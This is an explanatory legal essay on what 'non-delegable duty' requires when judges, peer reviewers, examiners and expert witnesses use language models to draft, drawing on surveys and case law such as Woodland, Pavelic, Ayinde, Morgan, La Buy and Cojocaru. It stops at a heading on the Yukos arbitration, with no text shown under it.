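# Non-delegable duties and AI drafting by judges, peer reviewers, examiners and expert witnesses

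## The four roles and what language models do in them

Judges, peer reviewers, examiners and expert witnesses are each appointed to give a personal judgment. A court, journal, university or party to a lawsuit chooses someone with suitable training, who studies the material and gives an opinion that other people act on. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people in these roles have used language models to help with the reading and writing. Lawyers call some duties non-delegable, a term with more than one meaning. Courts, journals, conferences and examining bodies now have to settle what the term requires when a program drafts a document and a person signs it.

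### What each role produces

A judge produces a decision and written reasons for it. The losing side reads the reasons to learn why it lost and whether an appeal is worth the money. An appeal court checks them for legal errors, and in common-law countries such as England and the United States, later courts may follow them in similar cases. By signing, the judge affirms that they considered the case, reached the outcome and hold the reasons given for it.

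A peer reviewer, or referee, is a researcher who assesses a colleague's manuscript or grant application for a journal, conference or funder. The reviewer writes a report, often only a page or two long, with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. The editor relies on this report, often without the background to check the technical detail, and so do readers who later treat the published paper as vetted. Many reviewers stay anonymous to the authors, so they may not sign the report in the ordinary sense, but they promise the editor that they have read the manuscript, know the field and will keep the text confidential.

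An examiner marks examinations or judges a thesis. A thesis examiner usually writes a report, but the examiner of a written paper may give only a mark and a few comments in the margin. The candidate relies on that mark, as do universities and employers who will never see the script. By giving it, the examiner implicitly promises that a competent person applied the stated criteria to the candidate's work.

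An expert witness is a specialist, such as a surgeon or accountant, who gives a court an opinion on matters that the judge or jury cannot assess unaided. One side usually pays the expert, but the expert also owes duties to the court. By signing the report, the expert promises that the opinion is their own and honestly held. They may have to defend it under cross-examination, which judges, reviewers and examiners rarely face.

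In all four roles, the reader sees a document and infers that someone did the thinking behind it. That inference used to be fairly safe, if only because it was hard to write a coherent ten-page report on a technical subject without reading the material. A language model can now produce such a report in minutes, whether or not the person who signs it has read the material.

### How a language model writes, and why it invents citations

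A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so drafting a judgment of three thousand words takes several thousand steps. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions.

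The model does not look up law reports at any point in that loop. Legal citations have a rigid form (two surnames, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page, a year), which a model trained on many of them easily reproduces. The correct sequence is by far the most probable one for a famous case, but for an obscure point of law many sequences may be about equally probable, and the model still outputs one of them. A false statement, quotation or citation in plausible form is usually called a hallucination. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports one US federal judge's account of a small test. A law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI memo were fake.

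Developers of legal tools reduce invented citations by having the program first retrieve real cases from a database and add them to the model's input. The model can still misstate what a real case decided. Wu (2026) reports in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that Stanford University researchers tested the tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two large legal publishers, in 2024 and found mistakes in 17 to 33 percent of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

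### Five kinds of help with one case file

A program can help find material, summarise it, edit the person's own text, draft the reasons, or propose the outcome. Suppose a judge has a 300-page file on a company's dismissal of a 58-year-old manager. She says the reason was her age, and the company says it was restructuring. The company has asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on the ground that no real dispute about the facts remains. The file holds the written arguments, a thick set of depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial) and several years of office emails.

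Judges use language models to find material in case files and in the law. For example, a judge can upload a file and ask for every remark that might show age bias. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, described an almost identical request to Wu. The judge can read each listed passage in context, but omissions are harder to catch because a list that lacks a relevant email looks just like a complete one. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks her tool for the controlling California authorities on a given subject.

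The judge asks a language model to summarise the file as a timeline of the dismissal. Rodriguez says his clerks would spend 30 to 60 minutes on a chronology that the tool produces at once. The danger is that the judge then relies on the summary instead of the file. Another federal judge told Jaitley et al. that a colleague's tool had summarised a transcript and included a witness who never testified.

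When a judge asks a model to tighten a draft she has written, the model has less room to add anything because her reasoning is already on the page. A careless edit can still change a legal test, for example by turning "may" into "must". Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, a summary of a webinar on judicial use, reports that some judges also have a model rewrite finished rulings in plain language, at a sixth- or eighth-grade reading level.

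**Drafting the reasons.** The judge concludes that the emails give a jury something to weigh, so the case must go to trial. She tells the model the outcome and asks it to write the ruling. Rodriguez sometimes works this way after he has decided, in areas of law he knows well. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, says that adding facts and case law to a draft always takes less time than starting from scratch. But the judge in the example supplied only a conclusion and perhaps one ground for it. The model supplies the other reasons, and it may base the ruling on an argument she never considered. Its training text can also bias the framing. Cyberjustice Laboratory gives the example of employment discrimination, where a model may set out the law in a way that favours the employer because so much online commentary comes from the defence side. This is an illustration, not a measured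 effect, but it would bear directly on this case.

**Proposing the outcome.** Here the judge asks a model whether to grant the motion before she has made up her mind. Jessner, Patterson and Rodriguez all told Wu that they do not rely on AI to decide how to rule, but some of their requests come close to that. Patterson's court uses a tool to analyse the law on the basis of the parties' filings and assess whether a claim has good law behind it. Rodriguez may ask for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument before a hearing. A judge who first reads a list of one side's weaknesses will probably come to the hearing with a view, even though the list is not a proposed ruling.

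The order of events matters as much as the type of help. A model that drafts a ruling after the judge has decided is writing up her conclusion, but a draft she requests before deciding is in effect a proposed outcome with arguments for it. Nobody reading the signed ruling could tell which had happened.

### How many judges and reviewers use them

The best evidence on judges comes from Jaitley and colleagues, who emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who answered (22.3 percent), 61.6 percent had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Tools built into legal research services were more popular than general ones such as ChatGPT.

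The questionnaire also had a list of tasks, which 110 judges completed. The tasks correspond roughly to the five kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Nearest task in the survey | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding material | Conduct legal research | 33 (30.0%) |
| Finding material | Review documents | 17 (15.5%) |
| Summarising | Prepare timelines; summarise text or audio | under 10% for each |
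| Editing | Edit documents filed in cases | 3 (2.7%) |
| Drafting the reasons | Draft documents filed in cases | 2 (1.8%) |
| Proposing the outcome | Inform decisions | 5 (4.5%) |
| Proposing the outcome | Make decisions | 2 (1.8%) |

Two judges in 110 said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other case documents, but that figure is uncertain. Jaitley and colleagues put the survey's general margin of error at about nine percentage points, and with counts this small, sampling error alone would allow a true share of around 6 percent. Judges chose whether to reply, and the survey ran at the end of a year in which two federal judges had to correct orders containing invented citations, so some may have preferred not to mention drafting. The answers are also not fully consistent, since 51 percent ticked "I don't use AI in my work" but only 38.4 percent had answered "never" for every listed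 tool. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support any conclusion about appeal courts.

Law clerks write first drafts in many federal chambers. The judges reported somewhat more AI use by the people around them than by themselves, with legal research at 39.8 percent, and some said they did not know what their clerks did with AI. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibit AI in chambers, a third permit it and a quarter have no official policy. Several of those who permit it allow research but forbid drafting. One of them wrote, "We make the decision. We write the opinions."

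*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts, summarises one-hour interviews that researchers held in October and November 2025 with 13 early-adopting judges in ten states. All 13 used generative AI and insisted that judges must remain "the deciders". Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that they used it mostly for low-risk work such as planning training events. Some had tried drafting opinions with it, but only after deciding the case independently. Several compared the model to a judicial intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. Several also avoided it for legal research, the most common use among federal judges, because checking the output used up the time saved. Since the researchers chose early adopters, the interviews cannot show how many judges use AI this carefully.

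Newer figures suggest that drafting with AI is more common in state and local courts than in federal ones. *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Institute survey of 116 state, county and municipal judges and court staff, found that drafting and editing documents were the most common uses of AI. About half of the judges and law clerks used it for legal research. Most respondents relied on public tools such as ChatGPT. One judge who had lost a clerk to funding cuts was using AI tools to transcribe hearings and to compare cases with the relevant law. These results do not contradict the federal ones, because the respondents included administrators and IT staff, whose documents are often letters and notices. Thomson Reuters also sells legal AI, so the results should be read with some caution.

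Outside the United States, the available counts cover tools, not users. *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, lists 82 projects that use generative AI for texts, summaries and drafts. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) reported in its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) that courts were increasingly deploying language models for research and drafting. The commission knew of no court that had fully automated its decisions, and noted that countries still have no systematic way of collecting data on how the tools affect courts' work.

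Reviewers seem to have gone further than judges. Frontiers, a publisher of open-access journals, surveyed 1,645 researchers, and its *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53 percent of reviewers use AI tools. The share was 77 percent in China, 46 percent in Europe and 31 percent in North America, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). Other publishers found lower numbers. IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025) reports that 32 percent of physical scientists surveyed that year had used generative AI as reviewers, and Wiley's 2024 global survey found 12 percent. The surveys differ in field, year and wording, so the spread probably reflects both real growth and differences in who answered. The physical scientists most often used the tools to edit for grammar and flow, but UKSG's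 *How is AI used in peer review?* reports that 13 percent said they upload whole manuscripts to a chatbot to summarise or digest them. Those reviewers are handing over part of the reading, and usually breaking confidentiality as well.

Official statements agree on the general principle. The judiciary of England and Wales wrote in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026 that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". That principle settles little about the judge with the 300-page file. Suppose she reads the machine's timeline instead of the depositions, decides in ten minutes that the case should go to trial, and signs reasons that a model wrote. No program replaced her as the decision-maker, but it is less clear whether she did what the parties were entitled to expect. Similar doubts arise over a reviewer's report, an examiner's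 mark and an expert's opinion. In each role, the question is which acts the named person must perform, and why.

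## Three legal meanings of "non-delegable duty"

Lawyers use the phrase "non-delegable duty" for three different rules, so the phrase alone does not settle which acts a judge, reviewer, examiner or expert must perform in person. Under non-delegable liability, a person may hand over all the work but is still legally liable if someone does it badly. Under personal certification, a person may sign a document that others wrote, but must check it first. Under personal exercise, the person named by law must make the decision or form the opinion themselves. Arguments about AI drafting often wrongly apply authority on one of these rules to another.

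### Liability for other people's work

On 5 July 2000 a ten-year-old pupil suffered a serious brain injury after getting into difficulties during a school swimming lesson at a pool in Basildon, Essex. The lesson took place in school hours as part of the curriculum, but neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard worked for the education authority. A contractor, Beryl Stopford, supplied both through a business called Direct Swimming Services. The pupil's lawyers alleged that the teacher and lifeguard had been negligent and that the authority was liable for their negligence.

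English law normally gives no such claim. People are liable for their own carelessness, and an employer also answers for wrongs its employees commit at work (vicarious liability), but neither principle covers the carelessness of a truly independent contractor. A High Court judge therefore struck out the allegation before trial, and the Court of Appeal agreed by a majority. The UK Supreme Court, in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), unanimously restored it. Lord Sumption explained that some duties go beyond taking care oneself and require the defendant to see that whoever does the work takes care. The work "may well be delegable, and usually is", but the duty stays where it was. Leaving aside a group of older cases about hazardous operations and dangers on the highway, he found five features in the cases where courts had imposed such a duty:

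1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection, like a patient, a child, a prisoner or a care-home resident.
2. A relationship that existed before the accident puts the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and implies that the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect them. The school had charge of the pupil and authority over her.
3. The claimant has no say in whether the defendant does the work itself or uses others. Neither the pupil nor her parents chose the contractor.
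4. The defendant has handed a third party an integral part of that duty, together with the custody and control that go with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

The limits are fairly tight because Lord Sumption wanted the non-delegable duty to remain an exception. A school that takes its pupils to a zoo is not liable for a careless zookeeper. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for negligence at a hospital it had paid to treat soldiers and their families, because it had undertaken only to arrange the treatment. Lady Hale defended imposing the duty on schools by imagining three girls injured in equally careless swimming lessons. One attends a private school and can sue on the contract. Another attends a state school that employs its own swimming teachers, so she can rely on vicarious liability. The third attends a small state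 school that uses a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, this girl alone could not sue her school, which Lady Hale thought the public would find baffling.

This rule does not discourage delegation. Lord Sumption quotes Lord Macmillan, who said in a 1938 case about a coal company that an employer who lacks the technical knowledge to keep a workplace safe must act through someone who has it. The point is even clearer for a hospital, because an organisation can treat patients only through people.

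### When the contractor is a program

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, applied this reasoning to AI in its final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which explains how existing private law would treat unintentional harm.

The drafters conclude that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains the reasoning. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, so the other must be a legal person who is liable. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

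That leaves a gap similar to the one in Lady Hale's example. A patient can rely on vicarious liability if an employed radiologist misreads a scan, but not if a program does, at least when no employee was careless in using it. The consultation draft stopped there, but the final version adds a discussion of non-delegable duties, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out. In its example, an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on.

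The trust can then try to recover some of the money under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a party that is liable for damage claim a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin warn in *New tech old law part 2* (2026) that the trust's contract with the developer may limit or exclude that claim. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) therefore advises healthcare providers to negotiate strong indemnities (promises to reimburse) when they buy such tools.

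It is less clear how far the example extends *Woodland*. Mishcon de Reya read the statement to mean that the trust would probably be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI. That is right in that the trust itself need not have been negligent. But Lord Sumption described a duty to see that others take care, not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and his fifth feature requires a negligent third party. A developer that skipped obvious testing would meet that requirement. If instead the developer tested the tool thoroughly, the hospital used it sensibly, and it still misread a scan in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, it is hard to say whose carelessness puts the trust in breach. The statement is not binding, and a court will have to settle the point.

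The statement also has limited relevance to the four roles. Whittaker (2026), who advised on it, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it excludes issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, so it does not address whether a judge or official may let a program decide. In any case, people in the four roles rarely owe the kind of duty that *Woodland* describes. A litigant is not in the judge's care as a pupil is in a school's, nor is a manuscript's author in the referee's. Judges in England and the United States are also generally immune from damages claims over their judicial acts. Telling a judge that she is liable for whatever her software writes would therefore mean little if "liable" meant that the losing party could sue her.

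### A duty to check before signing

In US federal trial courts, *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each paper in their own name. After an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal arguments have some basis and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will.

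In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court had to decide who bears that duty. Ray LeFlore represented a writer who accused Marvel and others of using his film script without permission. The defendants produced documents that gave them the right to develop it, and LeFlore then alleged that they had forged his client's signatures. During the case he went into partnership with Radovan Pavelic and began signing papers on the firm's behalf. The forgery claim failed at trial for lack of evidence. The judge found that LeFlore had not investigated it sufficiently and imposed a $100,000 penalty on the firm, which he later split equally between the firm and LeFlore.

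Eight of the nine justices held that the rule, as then worded, allowed no penalty against the firm. Justice Scalia accepted that partners normally share liability for each other's work, but thought Rule 11 departed from the usual assumption that people can delegate. A signing lawyer cannot rely on "some trusted subordinate", or on a partner, to make sure a paper is sound, because the signature also represents that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment". The rule's purpose was to make the signer recognise a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications*, the US Supreme Court later applied the same words to a client who signs a court paper.

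This duty requires the signer to judge for themselves whether the finished paper is true and legally arguable, but not to have written it. Junior lawyers draft many of the papers that senior lawyers sign. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 accepted that what counts as a reasonable inquiry may depend on whether the signer relied on another member of the bar. That allowance does little to help a signer who relied on a chatbot, which is not a member of the bar.

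Justice Marshall, dissenting alone, argued that a court could hold both the individual and the firm to account, and that lawyers might take more care if their carelessness also cost their firm money. The rulemakers adopted his result in 1993, and a firm must now share responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Yet the committee's notes still describe the person who signs as having "a nondelegable responsibility to the court", so the signer must still do the checking. The notes also make the standard for legal arguments objective, to rule out an "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous ones. A lawyer's sincere belief that an invented case was real would therefore not be a sufficient defence.

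English judges reached a similar position without a signature rule. In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court considered two sets of false citations together. In the first case, a barrister had cited five cases that do not exist. She denied using generative AI, and the judges concluded that she had either deliberately invented the citations or been untruthful about using AI. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities in a claimant's documents did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

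The judges held that a lawyer who uses AI for research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them, but they did not forbid such research. Edge (2025), a barrister, reports that the duty equally binds a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, and that the court compared this with relying on the work of a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister. The comparison is sound on who is responsible but may mislead on how much to check. A supervisor can ask a trainee where a case came from, and a trainee who invented one would probably lose their career, so it may be reasonable to read only a sample of a trusted trainee's citations, whereas a lawyer using a language model needs to open every case.

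The duty also covers the choice of helper. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* reports that the judges referred the instructing solicitor to his regulator, although he had not deliberately put false material before the court. Edge adds that the regulator was to examine what he had done to check the barrister's competence and experience. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), a judge considering whether a solicitor should personally pay the other side's costs directed him to *Ayinde* on the seriousness of citing fictitious authorities. Expert witnesses have been similarly criticised for declarations with false citations.

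### A duty to decide in person

The oldest of the three ideas has a Latin maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, or "a delegate may not delegate". A person or body that receives a power from Parliament, or from the parties to a dispute, may not pass it on without permission, because whoever gave the power chose them to use it.

Two cases about British dockers show how strictly judges can apply this. After the Second World War, a statutory scheme for employment in the ports gave the power to discipline workers to local dock labour boards, whose members represented both employers and workers. The London board passed that power to its port manager, who suspended a group of dockers during a dispute. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect because the scheme had given the decision to the board. The board also argued that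 it had approved the manager's action afterwards, but Lord Justice Denning said that a body with no power to delegate a decision has no power to ratify it either.

In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957) a docker had failed to report for a job, and a disciplinary committee set up by his local board dismissed him. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held the dismissal invalid because the board should have decided the matter itself. It did not require proof that the committee had treated him unfairly or that the board would have reached a different result. The judges held that whether such a power can be delegated depends on the nature of the duty and the character of the body that holds it. Lord Somervell gave the example of an official whose duty is to appoint someone to a post. The official may take advice, but he may not authorise another person to make the appointment without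 coming back to him. That distinction between advice and decision is probably the most useful part of the old cases for thinking about language models.

Government departments could not function if the rule against delegation applied to ministers in full. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a civil servant had signed the notice requisitioning a food company's factory in wartime. The company objected that the Commissioners, who held the power, had never considered the matter. Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to attend to each in person, so responsible officials act for them. Constitutionally, an official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. This is known as the *Carltona* principle. A statute can still require a minister to act in person.

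Lord Greene's reasoning only partly supports treating a program as such an official. His point about the volume of work would apply easily, but he also relied on officials holding a responsible position in the department, and a program would not hold such a position. Parliament has sometimes avoided the question by legislating. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, which suggests that the drafters did not want to depend on *Carltona* alone. Judges have no equivalent principle, even though some have copied text from their clerks or from the lawyers in a case.

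Lord Greene and Lord Justice Denning also wrote the hospital judgments of 1942 and 1951 that the Supreme Court adopted in *Woodland*. Each judge's rulings were consistent, because a hospital promises its patients careful treatment, which any competent person can supply, whereas a docker facing suspension was entitled to a decision by the board. No other body's decision could replace it, however careful.

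### One false paragraph under each rule

Suppose a lawyer working on a dispute about faulty machinery uses a language model that her firm bought from a supplier. The model writes a paragraph stating that the buyer inspected the machines on delivery and accepted them, but no inspection took place. The lawyer signs the document containing the paragraph.

If the document is a letter of advice to a client, the main issue is liability. Lord Sumption noted that a party who contracts to do work carefully is normally taken to promise that whoever does the work will do it carefully. The client can therefore hold the firm liable for its supplier's carelessness, and the firm may in turn have a claim against the supplier.

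If the paper is for a US federal court, the lawyer must have made a reasonable inquiry before signing it. If she checked the paragraph against the delivery records, she may well have complied, even if those records contained a forged inspection report. If she skimmed it and signed, she risks sanctions, and it does not help her that a reputable company built the tool.

Suppose instead that she is the arbitrator, a private judge appointed by both sides to settle the dispute. England's Arbitration Act 1996 describes an arbitrator's authority as personal. If she studied the evidence, decided for the seller on another ground and missed the false paragraph in a draft of her reasons, the award is still her decision, though the mistake may give grounds for a challenge. If she uploaded the file and signed whatever came back, she did not make the decision the parties had asked her to make.

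The table adds the opposite case, in which the paragraph is accurate but she signed without reading it.

| Rule | May be handed over | Must stay with the person | Paragraph false, but she checked with care | Paragraph true, but she signed unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-delegable liability | All of the work | Liability for careless work | Firm may still be liable if the supplier was careless | No harm, so no claim |
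| Personal certification | Research and drafting | Checking before signing | Probably no breach | She failed to check, though the court may never find out |
| Personal exercise | Advice and clerical help; how much drafting is disputed | The decision or opinion | Still her decision, with an error | Not her decision |

As the last column shows, accuracy tests cannot settle every argument about AI drafting. A tool that never made a mistake would remove nearly all the practical risk under the first two rules, but the arbitrator who signed its draft without reading it would still not have decided the case.

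Responsibility for a tool's output is not a reason to forbid using the tool, though it is often treated as one. In the *Woodland* sense, responsibility for delegated work presupposes that delegation is allowed, and in *Ayinde* the judges imposed a duty to check because lawyers may use AI. A ban needs a further reason, such as that using the tool would breach confidentiality or that the named person must do the task alone.

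The opposite mistake is more tempting for institutions because it lets them permit almost anything. A policy may allow a decision-maker to use AI freely as long as they accept full responsibility for the result. That works for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, but it would not have worked for the London dock board. Compensating every suspended docker would not have made the suspensions valid. On Denning's reasoning, the board's signature would not have made them valid either if it only approved what the manager had already decided. The board could have heard the cases itself, treated the manager's report as advice, and reached the same result by its own decision.

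## What "deciding in person" meant before language models

In the dock cases nobody disputed that someone other than the board had disciplined the men. A breach is harder to prove when the right person signs and the losing side suspects that someone else did the thinking. Courts faced that suspicion long before language models existed, in disputes about officials' staff, court-appointed lawyers, opposing counsel and arbitrators' assistants. They generally required the named person to consider the material and reach the conclusion, but seldom to write the text. They also made it hard for outsiders to learn what had happened before the signature.

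### The Secretary of Agriculture and the stockyards

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping the fees that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony, and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral arguments. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had denied them the "full hearing" the statute required because he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not read their written arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him.

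In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court sent the case back so that the government would have to answer the allegation that an official had decided the matter without considering the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." The Court disagreed with the government, which had argued that courts should presume officials do their duty, that officials take full legal responsibility for what they sign, and that agencies might be unable to function if every disappointed party could question officials about how carefully they had deliberated.

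Hughes required the Secretary to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified his order, but not to attend the hearing. An examiner could take the evidence, "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing. Of the five kinds of help, Hughes accepted finding and summarising, but required the person who signed to do the weighing.

The Secretary had signed a statement that he had carefully considered the entire record. Hughes refused to treat it as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the statute just by saying he had done so. He also rejected the argument that a court need only ask whether the evidence supports the findings. Courts defer to an official's findings only because they assume that he studied the evidence and conscientiously reached those conclusions. On the facts alleged, the Secretary took responsibility for the order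 without hearing the argument, which was made to an Assistant Secretary who took no responsibility for the order. A judge who signs a ruling on a file that only a program has processed is in much the same position as the Secretary.

The agencies then questioned the Secretary, Henry Wallace. He said that he had dipped into the transcript, which ran to about 10,000 pages, from time to time to get its drift. He had also read the agencies' written argument and talked to the staff who had analysed the evidence. When the case returned in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court was willing to assume that he had understood enough, so the standard was much lower in practice than Hughes's sentence suggests. The Court still held the order void, because officials who had argued the government's side had drafted the findings and the agencies had no chance to answer them before Wallace adopted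 them.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). By then the Secretary had set new fees for the disputed years, and the agencies had again questioned him in court about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter held that the trial court should never have allowed this. He reasoned that nobody may question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

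The duty to consider the evidence survived, but parties lost the most direct way to prove a breach. In most later disputes they had to rely on the text itself or on evidence they found by chance.

### A judge who sent the trial elsewhere

A judge can also hand over part of a case openly. Walter La Buy, a federal judge in Chicago, had two antitrust lawsuits before him. In one, 87 shoe-repair businesses accused manufacturers and retailers of fixing the price of supplies. When the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated a six-week trial, he referred both cases to a special master, an outside lawyer whom a court appoints for a defined task. The master was to hear the evidence and report his findings of fact and conclusions of law, but every party objected to the referral.

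In *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co.* (1957), the US Supreme Court called Judge La Buy's references of cases to a master for trial "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". La Buy had given three reasons: a congested calendar, the complexity of the cases and the length of the trials. Justice Clark answered that congestion was so common that references would become the rule if it justified them. He thought complexity was a reason for an experienced judge to try the case. A master could still calculate each plaintiff's damages once the judge had decided whether the defendants were liable. Four justices dissented, but only about whether the appeals court should have intervened before the trial ended.

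Three years later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a reference to a master in *Rogers v. Societe Internationale Pour Participations Industrielles et Commerciales*. It noted that the judge had proceeded cautiously and expected the parties to be able to come back to the court about the master's rulings.

Under the rules of the time, a judge sitting without a jury had to accept a master's findings unless they were clearly wrong, whereas a model's draft has no legal standing until the judge adopts it. But a judge who reads a draft only for glaring mistakes gives it, in practice, about as much weight as a master's findings had. *La Buy* also makes it hard to argue that courts may hand over the central issues because they are overloaded. It does not prevent a judge from using a program to tabulate damages.

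### Judges who copied from the winning side

Judges often borrow text from the lawyers who appear before them, and some US trial judges have asked the winning side to draft the detailed findings. *Memorandum from Hall to Liebman*, a litigation memo in the archive of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, describes a trial court that cut the defendants' 493 pages of proposed findings to 105 by deleting only redundant and extraneous material.

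In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), Phyllis Anderson had applied to run the recreation programme of Bessemer City, North Carolina, and lost to a male candidate. After the trial, the judge issued a short memorandum that found the city had turned her down because of her sex and gave his reasons. He then asked her lawyer to write fuller findings along the same lines. The appeals court examined those findings with special suspicion because a party had drafted them, which the US Supreme Court considered a mistake. Justice White criticised judges who adopt a party's text word for word, but he held that the findings still belong to the court and that the usual standard of review applies. He saw no reason to doubt that these findings were the judge's own considered conclusions, because the judge had set out the essentials before her lawyer wrote anything, the city had been able to object, and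 the final version differed considerably from the draft.

Xavier Rodriguez works in a similar order, deciding first and then having a model write up the ruling. Anderson's opponent, however, saw the draft and could challenge it.

In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a spread-betting company sued two clients over their losses. The trial judge found for the company in a judgment taken almost entirely from its barrister's written closing submissions. By one count the barrister had written 94 percent of the words, and the properties of the judge's electronic file still listed the barrister as its author. Lord Justice Underhill called this "thoroughly bad practice", but the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment because the judge's additions and changes showed that he had considered the clients' case. Sir Stephen Sedley remarked that information technology had made such copying "seductively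 easy", and also embarrassingly easy to prove.

The fullest statement of the law comes from Canada. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and his family sued the hospital, a nurse and several doctors. The trial judge found for the family and awarded about four million Canadian dollars. According to Mondaq's *Please Don't Copy This Reasoning*, he had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons from the family's submissions without acknowledgment. British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial by two votes to one. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) explains that the majority took the wholesale copying as strong evidence against the presumption that a judge has acted with integrity and impartiality. Justice Smith, dissenting, found the copying troubling but did not think it rebutted the presumption.

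The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously sided with Smith on this point in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013). Courts presume that a judge did the work of judging, and a challenger needs cogent evidence to displace that presumption. The evidence must lead a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances to conclude that the judge had not considered the facts, arguments and issues and decided them independently. Copying does not prove this by itself, even when the judge fails to name the source, because whether a judge credits a passage does not show whether they thought about it. It helped that the trial judge had written some parts himself and, according to the University of Hong Kong's summary of the case, had not accepted everything the family argued.

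Six years earlier, in *R. v. Teskey* (2007), the same Court had found the presumption displaced. A trial judge had convicted the defendant without giving reasons and delivered them more than eleven months later. The delay alone would not have been enough, but the judge had also visibly struggled to reach a verdict on circumstantial evidence and ignored repeated requests for his reasons, and the reasons referred to events after the verdict. A majority thought a reasonable person could suspect that he had written them to defend a result he had already announced. It therefore did not apply the usual presumption that a judge's reasons reflect the reasoning that led to the decision.

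In *Cojocaru*, ordinary review of the judge's reasons affected the outcome more than the challenge to how the judge had written them. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reports that the Supreme Court went on to the merits and left only one defendant liable. The other defendants won because the reasons contained legal and factual errors that an appeal court could identify from the text.

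These cases apply only partly to language models. Copying from a program does not suggest favouritism, as copying from one party does. But an opponent has already tested a party's submissions, while a model's draft reaches the judge untested, much as the officials' findings reached Wallace. Copying from a party is also easy to detect by laying the two documents side by side. Copying from a model can be checked this way only if somebody has kept a record of the session.

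### The assistant in the Yukos arbitration

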